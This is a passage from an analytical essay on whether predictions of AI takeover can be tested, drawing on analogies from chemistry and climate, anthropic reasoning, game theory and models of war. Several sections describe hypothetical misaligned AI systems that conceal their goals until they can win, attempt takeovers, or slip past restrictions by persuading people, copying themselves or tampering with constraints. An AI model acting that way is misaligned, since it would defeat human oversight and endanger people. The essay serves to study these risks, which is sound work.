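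The chess example supports the conditional claim that if an AI system is much better than humanity at getting its way in the real world and wants something incompatible with human survival, humanity will probably lose. But nobody has an equivalent of chess ratings for that contest, and humans start with all the factories and armies. The two sides also disagree about whether AI systems will want such a thing.

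In chemistry, a reaction at constant temperature and pressure moves towards the mixture with the lowest free energy, whatever route the molecules take. Chemists can calculate the final proportions from measured energies using K = e^(−ΔG°/RT), where K is roughly the ratio of products to starting materials at equilibrium, ΔG° is the energy difference between them, R is a constant and T is the temperature. For a simple reaction that turns one substance into another, a difference of −11.4 kilojoules per mole at room temperature gives a ratio of about 100 to 1.

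Instrumental convergence is the closest thing in the takeover argument to free energy in chemistry, because it would push systems with many different goals towards the same behaviour. But nobody has measured how strong that push is compared with the effects of training. Even knowing the endpoint can tell us little about timing. Diamond is less stable than graphite at normal pressure, but diamonds don't turn into graphite within a human lifetime. An obstacle such as an effective treaty on AI development could similarly delay a takeover, and MIRI itself hopes for one.

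Climate projections for 2100 work because average temperatures depend on how much energy the Earth absorbs and radiates away, while daily weather mostly averages out. Scientists can check their models against past climates, and anyone can check a simpler version by predicting that July in Paris will be warmer than January. These projections are conditional on future emissions, so a takeover theory isn't suspect just because it is conditional on someone building superintelligence. But the takeover theory has no equivalent of the energy balance, and there are no past cases to check it against.

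The asteroid is a poor example for Yudkowsky's side because astronomers predict an impact by calculating the asteroid's path. In early 2025, NASA's estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell close to zero within days as astronomers measured its orbit more precisely. If AI takeover were predicted the same way, critics would be right to demand intermediate predictions.

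In the other three cases, many different routes lead to the same result. The takeover theory also gives a reason to expect this, so its prediction is worth taking seriously. But without measurements, it deserves less confidence than a chemist's prediction of an equilibrium.

### Alice's rocket and the models nobody can solve

A mathematical model could in principle replace some of the missing measurements, and Kovarik and colleagues examine what such a model would need. They build on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They use "the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" to mean the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in extinction. It is weak because it leaves open how much optimisation would cause extinction and whether any real system could optimise that much.

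They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away. To check Bob's argument, they need a model that includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time. A drawing with a stationary Moon is useless, and one with a moving Moon is better but still insufficient if it leaves out the Moon's diameter. Alice and Bob don't need an accurate model of the whole flight, so they could check the argument even if calculus hadn't been invented yet.

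Kovarik and colleagues likewise derive one requirement for a model of extinction from each step of the argument. Familiar games and simulations fail to meet these requirements in instructive ways.

| Step in the argument | What the model must include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values exactly, because ideas like "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms | Human concerns that aren't built in as simple labels | A perfect simulation of the world, except that people care only about one variable |
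| An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to use up its surroundings | Surroundings that the agent can alter or dismantle | Gather Town, a virtual conference space full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | An outcome that represents extinction | The boat-racing game Coast Runners, where the worst outcome is a crash |
| A powerful agent can get around restrictions | Other agents to exploit, the ability to copy itself, restrictions it can tamper with, or effects its designers didn't foresee | A model of Earth built in Minecraft |

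To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could talk a person into acting for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk or find a trick that nobody thought of. A model that treats the circle as an unbreakable rule assumes that the circle will contain the robot, which is the question at issue.

The game's designers must also have tried to represent the real situation, which is why chess is a bad model of a war between medieval kingdoms. A rigorous proof requires experts to find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal, as they can for some kinds of poker.

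Each feature in the table makes such a proof harder, because it adds to the number of possible strategies. None of the examples that Kovarik and colleagues use to compare the conditions is solvable in this sense. They say it "seems possible" that any adequate model will be too complex to solve, but they don't prove it. Such a model could still be useful for experiments. So far, though, neither side has a theorem about extinction that rests on a realistic model.

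### What survivors can observe

Another problem is that people can only ever observe a history in which humanity has survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper on asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other natural catastrophes. They argued that people who estimate such risks from the past will tend to underestimate them, because the worst events leave no observers.

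A simple example of their reasoning starts with 100 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe that, nine times out of ten, kills all intelligent life or prevents it from evolving. About 50 planets avoid the catastrophe, and about 5 of the other 50 still end up with observers. Only 5 of these 55 planets with observers, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their record, although the true rate is 50%. If the catastrophe always ruled out observers, no one would ever find one in the record.

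*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Teruji Thomas, 2024) disputes that this creates a bias. Survival is itself evidence. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, but one gives a 50% chance of extinction in some period and the other gives 1%. Out of 100 planets under each theory, 50 would survive under the first and 99 under the second. A survivor should therefore lower the probability of the more dangerous theory from 50% to 50/149, or about 34%. An immortal observer who saw the planet survive from outside would make the same update.

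The philosopher John Leslie had earlier described a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner couldn't have observed anything else, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. People who reject this have to take their own survival as given, and then a record without catastrophes can't help them choose between the two theories. That position is more natural for the distant past, when nobody was around to make a prediction. People today can write down what they expect from AI over the next ten years, so surviving those years would be an ordinary observation.

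Even without an anthropic shadow, the clean record is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's theory. According to the theory, people die after someone builds superintelligence, and no one has built it. People would be alive today whether the theory is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Unlike a successful takeover, a failed attempt would leave people able to report it. A long period without failed attempts would therefore count against versions of the theory in which systems act before they are sure to win.

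### What people can test beforehand

Evidence gathered before a catastrophe can't test the prediction of the catastrophe itself, but it can test several of the theory's premises. Researchers can test the fourth premise in part by settling on alignment methods using existing models, writing down how well they expect those methods to work on the next generation, and then checking. The non-review describes the whole problem this way, as a series of steps from models that people have studied to one they haven't. A good record across large jumps in capability would make it more plausible that methods carry over, although it couldn't include a jump to a system able to take over. Repeated failures as models became more capable would support Yudkowsky.

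Researchers could also study concealment separately by giving a model a hidden goal and seeing whether a second team, which doesn't know the goal, can find it. If detection gets harder with each generation while models are still far from able to take over, X is probably below Y, and later good behaviour should reassure people less. They could also examine whether models treat their successors as allies or competitors, since that affects whether a misaligned system would wait.

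The non-review's author asked what evidence from current systems would change the pessimists' expectations. One commenter wanted either models that almost never fail at safety-related tasks within their abilities, such as not deleting a user's codebase and not lying in their written reasoning, or a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The commenter added that such reliability probably wouldn't change their overall view, because it leaves other problems unsolved. Another commenter warned that researchers who try to drive failures to zero will see any fall in the rate as progress.

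An early takeover attempt would be the most informative evidence available before a catastrophe. A commenter who largely agrees with Yudkowsky accepts that a system might make an attempt with only a 10% chance of success if it expected more capable rivals later. Such an attempt would be strong evidence that training can produce systems that want to take over, but weaker evidence about the systems that chose to wait.

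## How much game theory rules out

An AI system considering a takeover attempt would have to weigh what it could gain, what it could lose by failing, and how people and other AI systems would respond. Game theory studies such decisions, and its results come with proofs. These proofs show only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they can make an argument based on game theory look more secure than one based on dragons or asteroids.

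The angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. A surveyor who measures a triangle between London, New York and Cape Town will get more than that, and should conclude that the Earth is curved, not that Euclid made a mistake. Similarly, the payoffs in the first trade-or-attack game described earlier imply that both sides attack, and no observation could refute that implication. If a government and an AI system traded peacefully for decades, the theorem would still be true, but the claim that they were playing that game would be false.

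So people can test only whether a real situation fits a model's assumptions. The test means less the more freely theorists can adjust the model afterwards. They often have several equilibria to choose from, and they can assign payoffs that nobody can observe and attribute any behavior the model still doesn't explain to mistakes.

### Cooperation and betrayal from the same payoffs

The first trade-or-attack game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which trading meant cooperating and attacking meant defecting. In a standard version, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. As before, two players who meet only once will both defect.

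Now suppose they keep playing, with no fixed last round, and each player multiplies payoffs by a weight δ for every round of waiting. With δ = 0.5, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 1.5 now. The weight can also represent the chance of another round. Each player's strategy is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever.

Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Neither player gains by defecting if

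3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. At 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9.

But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the weight, because nobody gains by cooperating with someone who always defects. The players could also take turns exploiting each other, so that each gets 5 in one round and 0 in the next, and switch to permanent defection if either breaks the pattern. This is an equilibrium if the weight is at least 0.25.

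The folk theorem generalises these examples. Any average payoffs that the players could reach through some mixture of outcomes can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to and everyone cares enough about the future. In this example, each player can guarantee 1 per round by always defecting, so any reachable pair with both averages above 1 is possible in equilibrium. On a graph with one player's average on each axis, these pairs cover two thirds of the reachable area.

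A repeated prisoner's dilemma is therefore compatible with lasting peace, permanent hostility and many outcomes in between. Predicting one of these requires a further argument about which equilibrium the players will reach. But no equilibrium leaves a player with a long-run average payoff below 1, and permanent cooperation is impossible if the weight on future payoffs is below 0.5. These results assume that the game continues. A player who could end it by eliminating the other has no reason to fear retaliation, so the folk theorem won't reassure people who expect an AI takeover.

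### Payoffs that nobody can observe

Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma once and both cooperate. An economist could save the theory by saying that they would have felt guilty about defecting, and that this made defecting against a cooperator worth less to them than cooperating, so mutual cooperation was an equilibrium. If both had defected, the economist could have said that they don't feel guilt. If we infer the players' payoffs from their choices, we can't use the same choices to test whether those payoffs are right.

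Researchers can avoid this by specifying the payoffs before they look at the behaviour. In the laboratory they pay people in cash, although people may care about other things too. In sport, they can safely assume that players want to win. Payoffs are harder to specify in advance for wars. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, warns that researchers will be tempted to use whether a government fought to infer its resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the losses and expense of fighting.

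Theorists have to assume the payoffs for AI systems that don't exist yet. If they give a superintelligent system a high payoff for seizing control, they have assumed the answer to one of the main questions in dispute, and the equilibrium they calculate from that payoff adds no support for the assumption.

### Mistakes that can explain any behaviour

In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, a model that allows for the mistakes real players make. Each player estimates the payoff of each action with some random error, then picks the action that looks best. In equilibrium, players correctly anticipate how likely the others are to choose each action, given that the others make errors too.

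Most applications use a particular formula, in which the probability of choosing action j is

e^(λuⱼ) divided by the sum of e^(λuₖ) over all available actions k.

Here uⱼ is the expected payoff of action j, and λ measures how strongly players respond to differences in payoff. If λ is 0, they choose at random. With two actions whose expected payoffs differ by 1, players choose the better one 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 95% of the time when λ is 3. As λ grows, behaviour approaches an ordinary equilibrium, in which players make no mistakes.

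Quantal response equilibrium fits laboratory behaviour in auctions, bargaining and many other games, often much better than ordinary equilibrium does. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, unless theorists restrict the errors, the model can match any behaviour in any normal-form game (one that a table of strategies and payoffs can describe). The only exception is behaviour in which players never use some action. The result holds even if the errors average out to zero and the error on one action is independent of the error on another. Without further restrictions on the errors, a good fit in a single game is therefore no evidence for the theory, however often people play the game.

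*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a simple example. Option A pays 1 and option B pays 2. The player always judges B's payoff correctly but misjudges A's by +2 with probability 0.9 and by −18 with probability 0.1, so the error averages zero. Nine times out of ten, A appears to pay 3, and the player picks it over B. By changing the numbers, a theorist could make the player pick the worse option any other percentage of the time.

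The theorem also makes the problem of hidden payoffs worse. If any payoffs are compatible with any behaviour, we can't learn anything about what people want by watching them play one game. Haile and colleagues conclude that testing quantal response equilibrium requires extra assumptions, for instance that the errors stay the same when the payoffs change. They don't conclude that the theory is wrong.

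Goeree and colleagues restore testable limits by putting four conditions on behaviour:

- Players choose every action with some probability.
- These probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- If an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, players choose it more often.
- Players choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

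The fourth condition excludes the example with options A and B. Goeree and colleagues use the following game to show how much else the conditions exclude. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the ordinary equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left one sixth of the time. Under the four conditions, Row must play Up at least half the time, and Column must play Left between one sixth and one half of the time. Only 16.7% of the possible combinations of these two frequencies meet both requirements, so the theory is easy to refute.

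The four conditions also predict that if the 9 rises, Row will play Up more often and Column will play Left less often. In the ordinary equilibrium, Row's behaviour doesn't change, because Row has to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's payoffs are the same as before. Laboratory experiments with similar games support the prediction from the four conditions. Economists use the term "comparative statics" for predictions about how behaviour shifts when a condition changes. These are often easier to test than predictions of a single outcome, because researchers may only need to know that a payoff rose, not its exact size.

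The fourth condition isn't always safe to assume, though. Someone who badly misjudges one option and judges another accurately may choose the first more often even if its payoff is lower. Goeree and colleagues admitted that such errors are plausible but knew of no systematic evidence of them.

### Why a particular war may be unpredictable

War is destructive, so both sides would usually be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce. According to the political scientist James Fearon, one reason they sometimes fight anyway is private information. Each government knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them.

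Gartzke argues that if this is why wars happen, nobody can predict which crises will turn into wars. Each government's offer already reflects what both governments know, so the difference between war and peace comes from errors in one government's estimate of the other. A government that could predict its own errors would correct them. Gartzke compares a world without such errors to a poker game in which every player keeps the same hand forever. Everyone would soon learn who wins, and there would be no point in betting.

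Theories of this kind are therefore better at predicting peace than war. They can identify countries that have no dispute or no means of fighting, but can't predict which of the remaining countries will fight. A few case studies can't refute such a theory, because it implies that the same conditions will sometimes lead to war and sometimes not.

In Gartzke's example, two countries are dividing $100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost country A $20. Country B knows its own cost of fighting, but A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. Gartzke calculated that war would break out 50% of the time. He suggested looking at a large sample of crises that met these conditions. About half of them should have ended in war.

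The calculation was wrong, as Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, explain. It had left out A's own cost of fighting, which makes A more cautious. If A demands d dollars, B fights whenever its cost is below d − 50, which has a probability of (d − 50)/C. A would get an average of $30 from a war, so its expected payoff is

30 × (d − 50)/C + d × [1 − (d − 50)/C].

This is largest when d = 40 + C/2, and the chance of war is then 1/2 − 10/C.

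| B's highest possible cost (C) | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $65 | 30% |
| $40 | $60 | 25% |
| $25 | $52.50 | 10% |
| $20 or less | $50 | 0% |

In the first row, A demands $65 and leaves B with $35. B prefers to fight if fighting would cost it less than $15, which happens 30% of the time.

The correction weakens Gartzke's comparison of war to a coin toss. Someone who knew that C was $25 could predict peace every time and be right in nine cases out of ten, although they still couldn't tell which crises would end in war. But the correction also makes the model harder to test. Researchers can't measure the costs of war well enough to know whether to expect war in 10% or 30% of crises, and the model can produce any rate from zero to 50% depending on those costs. Even comparative statics are less useful here than in the laboratory. A higher cost for A should make war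 less likely, but if countries with high costs also face different kinds of opponents, researchers can't easily separate the two effects.

Gartzke's argument implies that if humans and AI systems might fight because they misjudge each other, critics can fairly ask which conditions make conflict more likely, but not which incident will start it. Defenders of the theory also can't treat any single incident as strong confirmation. The argument doesn't apply to commitment problems, in which one side expects the other to break a bargain once that other side is strong enough. Gartzke thinks these problems rarely cause wars between states, but many arguments about AI rely on them.

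### Results that hold for every way of bargaining

In Gartzke's example, A makes a single demand that B can only accept or reject. A different procedure might produce a different result, and a real crisis has no fixed rules about who makes the first offer or whether a mediator can help. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) therefore look for results that hold in every equilibrium of every game in which two countries divide a prize and either can start a war at any time.

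They do this with a theorem called the revelation principle. Any negotiation, however complicated, can be replaced in the analysis by a mediator. Each country tells the mediator its private information, and the mediator imposes the outcome the negotiation would have produced. A country that could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained in the original negotiation by acting like a country with different private information, so the original behaviour wasn't an equilibrium. To show that no negotiation can guarantee peace, it is therefore enough to show that no mediator could guarantee it while giving both countries a reason to be honest.

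Peace can be guaranteed if the countries are unsure only about each other's costs, but not under every kind of uncertainty. In Gartzke's example, a rule that always splits the money equally would prevent war, because each side expects less than $50 from fighting. But peace is guaranteed only if countries with low costs get the same share on average as countries with high costs. If tougher countries could get a better deal, there would still be some chance of war.

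If the costs are known but the chances of winning aren't, peace can't always be guaranteed. Suppose that, on average, country 1 would win 70% of the time with the strongest army it might have, and country 2 would win 60% of the time with its strongest. Two such countries would together expect 130% of the prize before costs, so a procedure that guarantees peace exists only if the combined costs of war are at least 30% of the prize's value. If the costs are lower, an outside power could make up the difference with a subsidy.

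Finally, each country might know only how much fighting is worth to itself, and that the two values add up to less than the value of the prize. If all such combinations are equally likely, no procedure can guarantee peace. To keep both countries honest about their values and stop them from attacking, a mediator would have to hand out, on average, a third more than the prize is worth.

Because these results hold in every equilibrium, theorists can't avoid them by choosing a different one. The results can still be hard to test, because "some chance of war" might mean a very small chance, and a long peace would then be only weak evidence against the model. They are more useful for showing which facts matter to negotiated coexistence between humans and AI systems, such as whether the two sides would be unsure of each other's costs or of who would win.

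### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Some of the best tests of game theory outside the laboratory come from sport. A tennis player who always serves to the same side becomes easy to beat, so in equilibrium the server mixes serves to the left and right. Researchers can't calculate the equilibrium mixture, because they don't know the payoffs or which side the receiver is preparing to cover, but they can check whether both directions win equally often, as equilibrium requires. If serves to the left won more often, the server would use them more, and the receiver would start to cover that side. Each serve must also be independent of earlier ones, because the receiver could exploit any pattern.

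Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), studied about 3,000 serves from ten men's matches. They grouped the serves by server and by the side of the court he was serving from, which gave 40 games. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected equal win rates for left and right serves in only one game, when chance alone would produce about two rejections. The exception was Pete Sampras at the 1995 US Open, who from one side of the court won 20 of 33 points when serving to the left and 22 of 26 when serving to the right. The theory did worse in predicting that the direction of each serve would be independent of earlier ones, because players switched direction too often.

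Ten matches might not be enough to reveal small departures from equilibrium. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) used ball-tracking records of nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. Even with this much data, they couldn't reject equal win rates for men. Women's win rates were consistent with equilibrium when the receiver ranked in the top half of the women's sample, but clearly weren't when she ranked in the bottom half. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that covering the wrong side too often hurts a receiver more in men's tennis, where the serve is faster and the server wins 64% of points, against 58% in women's tennis. Neither men's nor women's serves were fully random.

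They also describe two studies of football penalties. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose collected 459 penalties from the top French and Italian leagues. As their model predicted, kickers aimed for the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there. Of the 27 kickers who took at least five penalties, five failed a test of equal scoring rates at the 10% level, when 2.7 would be expected to fail by chance. Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties and focused on players with at least 30 each. Only two of his 22 kickers failed a similar test at the 5% level. Penalties test the theory less cleanly than tennis does, because a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time and so isn't repeating the same game.

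Other researchers are less convinced that professionals play equilibrium strategies. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon* reports that players passed Walker and Wooders's tests, but argues that the test of equal win rates may be too weak and that players may choose a serve partly by how earlier serves went. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) included serves aimed at the receiver's body and tested whether every possible serving strategy gives the same chance of winning a service game (a group of points with the same server). They rejected that hypothesis and calculated that most elite servers could win significantly more often by changing their strategy.

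Equal win rates are a precise prediction that could have failed, and the evidence for them is mixed. Tennis is close to ideal for game theory because the rules are clear and both players want to win and have practised for most of their lives. Students in laboratory experiments do much worse. When Gauriot and colleagues applied their test to 5,250 decisions from a classic experiment, it decisively rejected equal win rates. In a first confrontation with a superintelligent AI system, humans would be more like the students than the tennis players, because they would be playing an unfamiliar game without practice. Even if theorists had the right payoffs and the game had only one equilibrium, people might not play it.

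### Giving credit for what a theory excludes

Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal point out that imprecise predictions are more likely to be correct, so a theory's precision should count as well as its error rate. The economist Reinhard Selten combined the two in *Properties of a measure of predictive success* (1991) by taking a theory's hit rate, the share of observations it gets right, and subtracting the share of possible outcomes it allows.

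| | Hit rate | Share of outcomes allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague theory | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Precise theory | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The precise theory is wrong four times as often but scores much higher. A theory that allows everything, such as quantal response equilibrium with unrestricted errors, has a hit rate of 1 and a score of 0. With the four conditions that Goeree and colleagues added, quantal response equilibrium allows only one sixth of the outcomes in their game, so it could score as high as 0.83. The folk theorem allows two thirds of the reachable payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it could score at most 0.33 there.

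To use Selten's measure on theories of AI takeover, researchers would have to agree on a list of possible outcomes and find a way to measure the share that each theory allows. The measure also requires many observations, so it can't score a prediction of a single catastrophe, but it could score predictions about how AI models behave across hundreds of tests. Suppose a theory allows misaligned models either to misbehave openly or to behave well until they can win. That theory would get nearly every test right and still score close to 0. A theory that predicts worse behaviour whenever models believe nobody is watching would be wrong more often, but could score much higher.

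## Predictions about conflict between humans and AI systems

Most disputes between states end without a war, and political scientists have built models to explain the exceptions. These models make more definite predictions than game theory in general because they specify what the two sides are dividing, what they would lose by fighting and how the balance of power is changing. Several authors have applied them to humans and AI systems. These authors mostly assume that the two sides want different things and ask whether they would fight about it.

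### Why war needs an explanation

Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The first side would win with probability 0.7. Fighting would reduce the first side's payoff by 0.1 and the second side's by 0.15.

War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.60 to the first side and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 to the second. The second side will accept any split that leaves it at least 0.15, so the first can have up to 0.85. Any split that gives the first side between 0.60 and 0.85 is therefore better for both sides than fighting.

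This is the bargaining range that James Fearon described in 1995. Its width, 0.25, is the combined cost of the war. If the first side's chance of winning were 0.5, the range would run from 0.40 to 0.65, so a change in the odds moves the range but doesn't eliminate it. An AI system stronger than humanity could demand more, but its strength alone wouldn't explain a war. The resulting peace could still be bad for humans. If the two sides in the original example had started with half each, the second would end up with between 0.15 and 0.40.

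Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a prize that can't be divided isn't enough to explain war. Control over humanity's future looks like such a prize, but the two sides could draw lots for it, with a 0.7 chance that the first side gets everything. They would have the same odds as in a war and avoid the losses from fighting, so the draw would be worth 0.70 and 0.30 to them instead of 0.60 and 0.15. However, the loser could ignore the result and start the war anyway, so Powell treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem. That leaves him with two broad explanations for war: the sides lack information about each other, or they can't commit to a bargain.

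Missing information can leave no split that both sides would accept. If the second side thinks the first would win with a probability of only 0.4, it expects 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 from war. The first side still wants 0.60, so the two demands add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole. With these costs, no split satisfies both sides if the first side's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds the second's estimate of that chance by more than 0.25.

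No single war can refute Fearon's claim that a bargaining range exists, because a theorist can always conclude that one of the two problems was present. Powell warns that "commitment problem" will be just a catch-all label if every war needs its own mechanism. The two explanations do, however, make different predictions about what happens as the sides learn about each other. If ignorance is the cause, learning should bring a settlement closer. But during 1939 Britain became more certain that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and it went to war. Long civil wars are also hard to blame on ignorance, since the fighters usually know each other's strength after a few years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

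### When a bargain won't last

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause wars even when both sides have complete information. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war gets it from then on. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The declining side would win with probability 0.8 now but only 0.3 later. The rising side makes the offer in the second period.

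If the declining side fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 in the first period, the whole prize. In the second period it could get only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 by fighting, so the rising side will offer it 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining side, so it attacks.

Both sides could have done better than by fighting. The rising side expects only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from the war. If it handed over the whole prize now and 0.6 of it later, the declining side would get 1.6 and the rising side 0.4. But once the rising side is strong, it has no reason to hand over more than 0.2, and the declining side knows this.

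If the declining side's later chance is 0.7, it can get 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 from peace, and a bargain exists. The table also shows what happens if the declining side makes the second offer.

| Declining side's later chance of winning | Value of war now | Most it can get from peace if the rising side makes the second offer | Most it can get from peace if it makes the second offer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
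| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The model predicts war whoever makes the offer if the later chance is 0.3, but at 0.5 the prediction depends on who makes the offer, which nobody could know in advance. Under Powell's general condition, war follows if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than the war would waste. The first row meets this condition because that amount grows by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, and the war would waste only 0.2.

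An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. Suppose two sides are evenly matched and war destroys a tenth of the prize. If each would win 56% of the wars it started, attacking is worth 0.56 × 0.9 = 0.504 of the prize to each side, and no split gives both sides that much.

Peace can be too expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. People who had to guard against powerful AI systems forever could face the same choice between continuing to pay for deterrence and going to war.

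### Why Goldstein expects a high risk of war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2026) applies both explanations to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out far stronger systems because a conflict with them wouldn't involve bargaining. He finds a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally.

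He expects humans and AI systems to be unusually ignorant of each other's strength. A benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between the two to learn from. Biological weapons might do nothing to an AI system, and the fighting might be over control of the internet instead of land.

Two sides that are equally unsure who would win can still settle, though, because being uncertain doesn't mean they disagree about the odds. Goldstein accepts this and gives further reasons why human and AI estimates might differ. AI systems may analyse evidence in unfamiliar ways, and people who think of them as docile tools may put the human side's chance of winning close to 1. Both sides also have a reason to bluff.

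Researchers could partly test Goldstein's argument about information now by asking people and AI models to forecast the results of the same simulated cyberattacks or war games. If their forecasts rarely differed by much, the argument would be weaker, though this wouldn't rule out bluffing in a real crisis.

Goldstein bases his argument about commitment on the expectation that AI systems will keep getting stronger. Developers can improve them predictably by adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may eventually speed up their own development. Humans would then be the declining side. He compares their position to Israel's in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

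In this model, humans have a reason to attack first, while they are still strong, but an AI system that expected this might attack before they did. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to hide their goals until they can win. The theories therefore differ about who starts the conflict and when, and people could observe both in a failed attempt.

Powell's analysis also suggests that how smoothly AI systems improve matters as much as how far they get. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over whether AI systems may improve themselves, because even a limited right to do so would shift power towards them. But Powell describes a model by Fearon in which each concession makes the other side slightly stronger, and the two sides never fight as long as small concessions shift power only slightly. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, war becomes certain only if a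 single concession raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

Humans and AI systems could perhaps agree to let the AI systems improve themselves in small steps. An off-switch is harder to bargain over, because removing it may change the balance of power all at once. Researchers can measure how suddenly AI models improve at particular tasks, but a sudden gain on a benchmark doesn't necessarily bring an equally sudden rise in an AI system's chance of winning a war.

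Goldstein also asks whether the two sides could keep a war limited. He uses the following payoffs, with one side's payoff listed first.

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side's best reply is to match the other's choice of restraint or total war. A side should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will. Human enemies reach that confidence with the help of focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many focal points depend on symmetry between the two sides. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

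The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated focal points with a game in which players win if they all pick the same positive number without talking. People tend to pick 1. Anyone can play such games with AI models today. If people and models often agreed, that would count against the claim that they lack common focal points, but it would be weaker evidence about whether they would show restraint in a war.

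Goldstein's remedies address the causes of conflict he identifies. To reduce disagreement, he recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and more research into how AI systems work. To slow the shift in power, he would cap the growth of capabilities and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. Some of his proposals are in tension, since he wants AI systems to resemble humans so that the two sides can coordinate, but also to differ from one another so that they can't easily unite.

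### Trade and legal rights

Goldstein also proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts, a remedy he and Peter Salib defend in joint work. They start from a prisoner's dilemma between humanity and an AI system, with payoffs in the same proportions as the standard version described earlier, so both sides attack. Property and contract rights would let the two sides trade repeatedly, so each would lose future gains by attacking.

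This proposal is attractive because it could work even if nobody solves the alignment problem. A misaligned system only has to care about what it could get by trading. Rights would also protect its earnings from confiscation, so it would have less reason to attack in self-defence.

The threat of retaliation can't prevent an attack if success would end the relationship, but the value of future trade still might. Suppose an AI system gains 2 a year from trading with humans and gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, so permanent trade is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. It won't attack to seize assets worth 15. If human work becomes less useful and the yearly gain falls to 1, trade is worth only 10, and the system gains more by attacking.

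Contracts are also harder to enforce when power shifts. In the two-period example, a contract that guaranteed the declining side 0.6 of the prize later would prevent the war, but a court would have to enforce it against the rising side once that side had become stronger. The case for rights as a way to keep the peace is therefore strongest while AI systems still depend on human labour, chips and courts.

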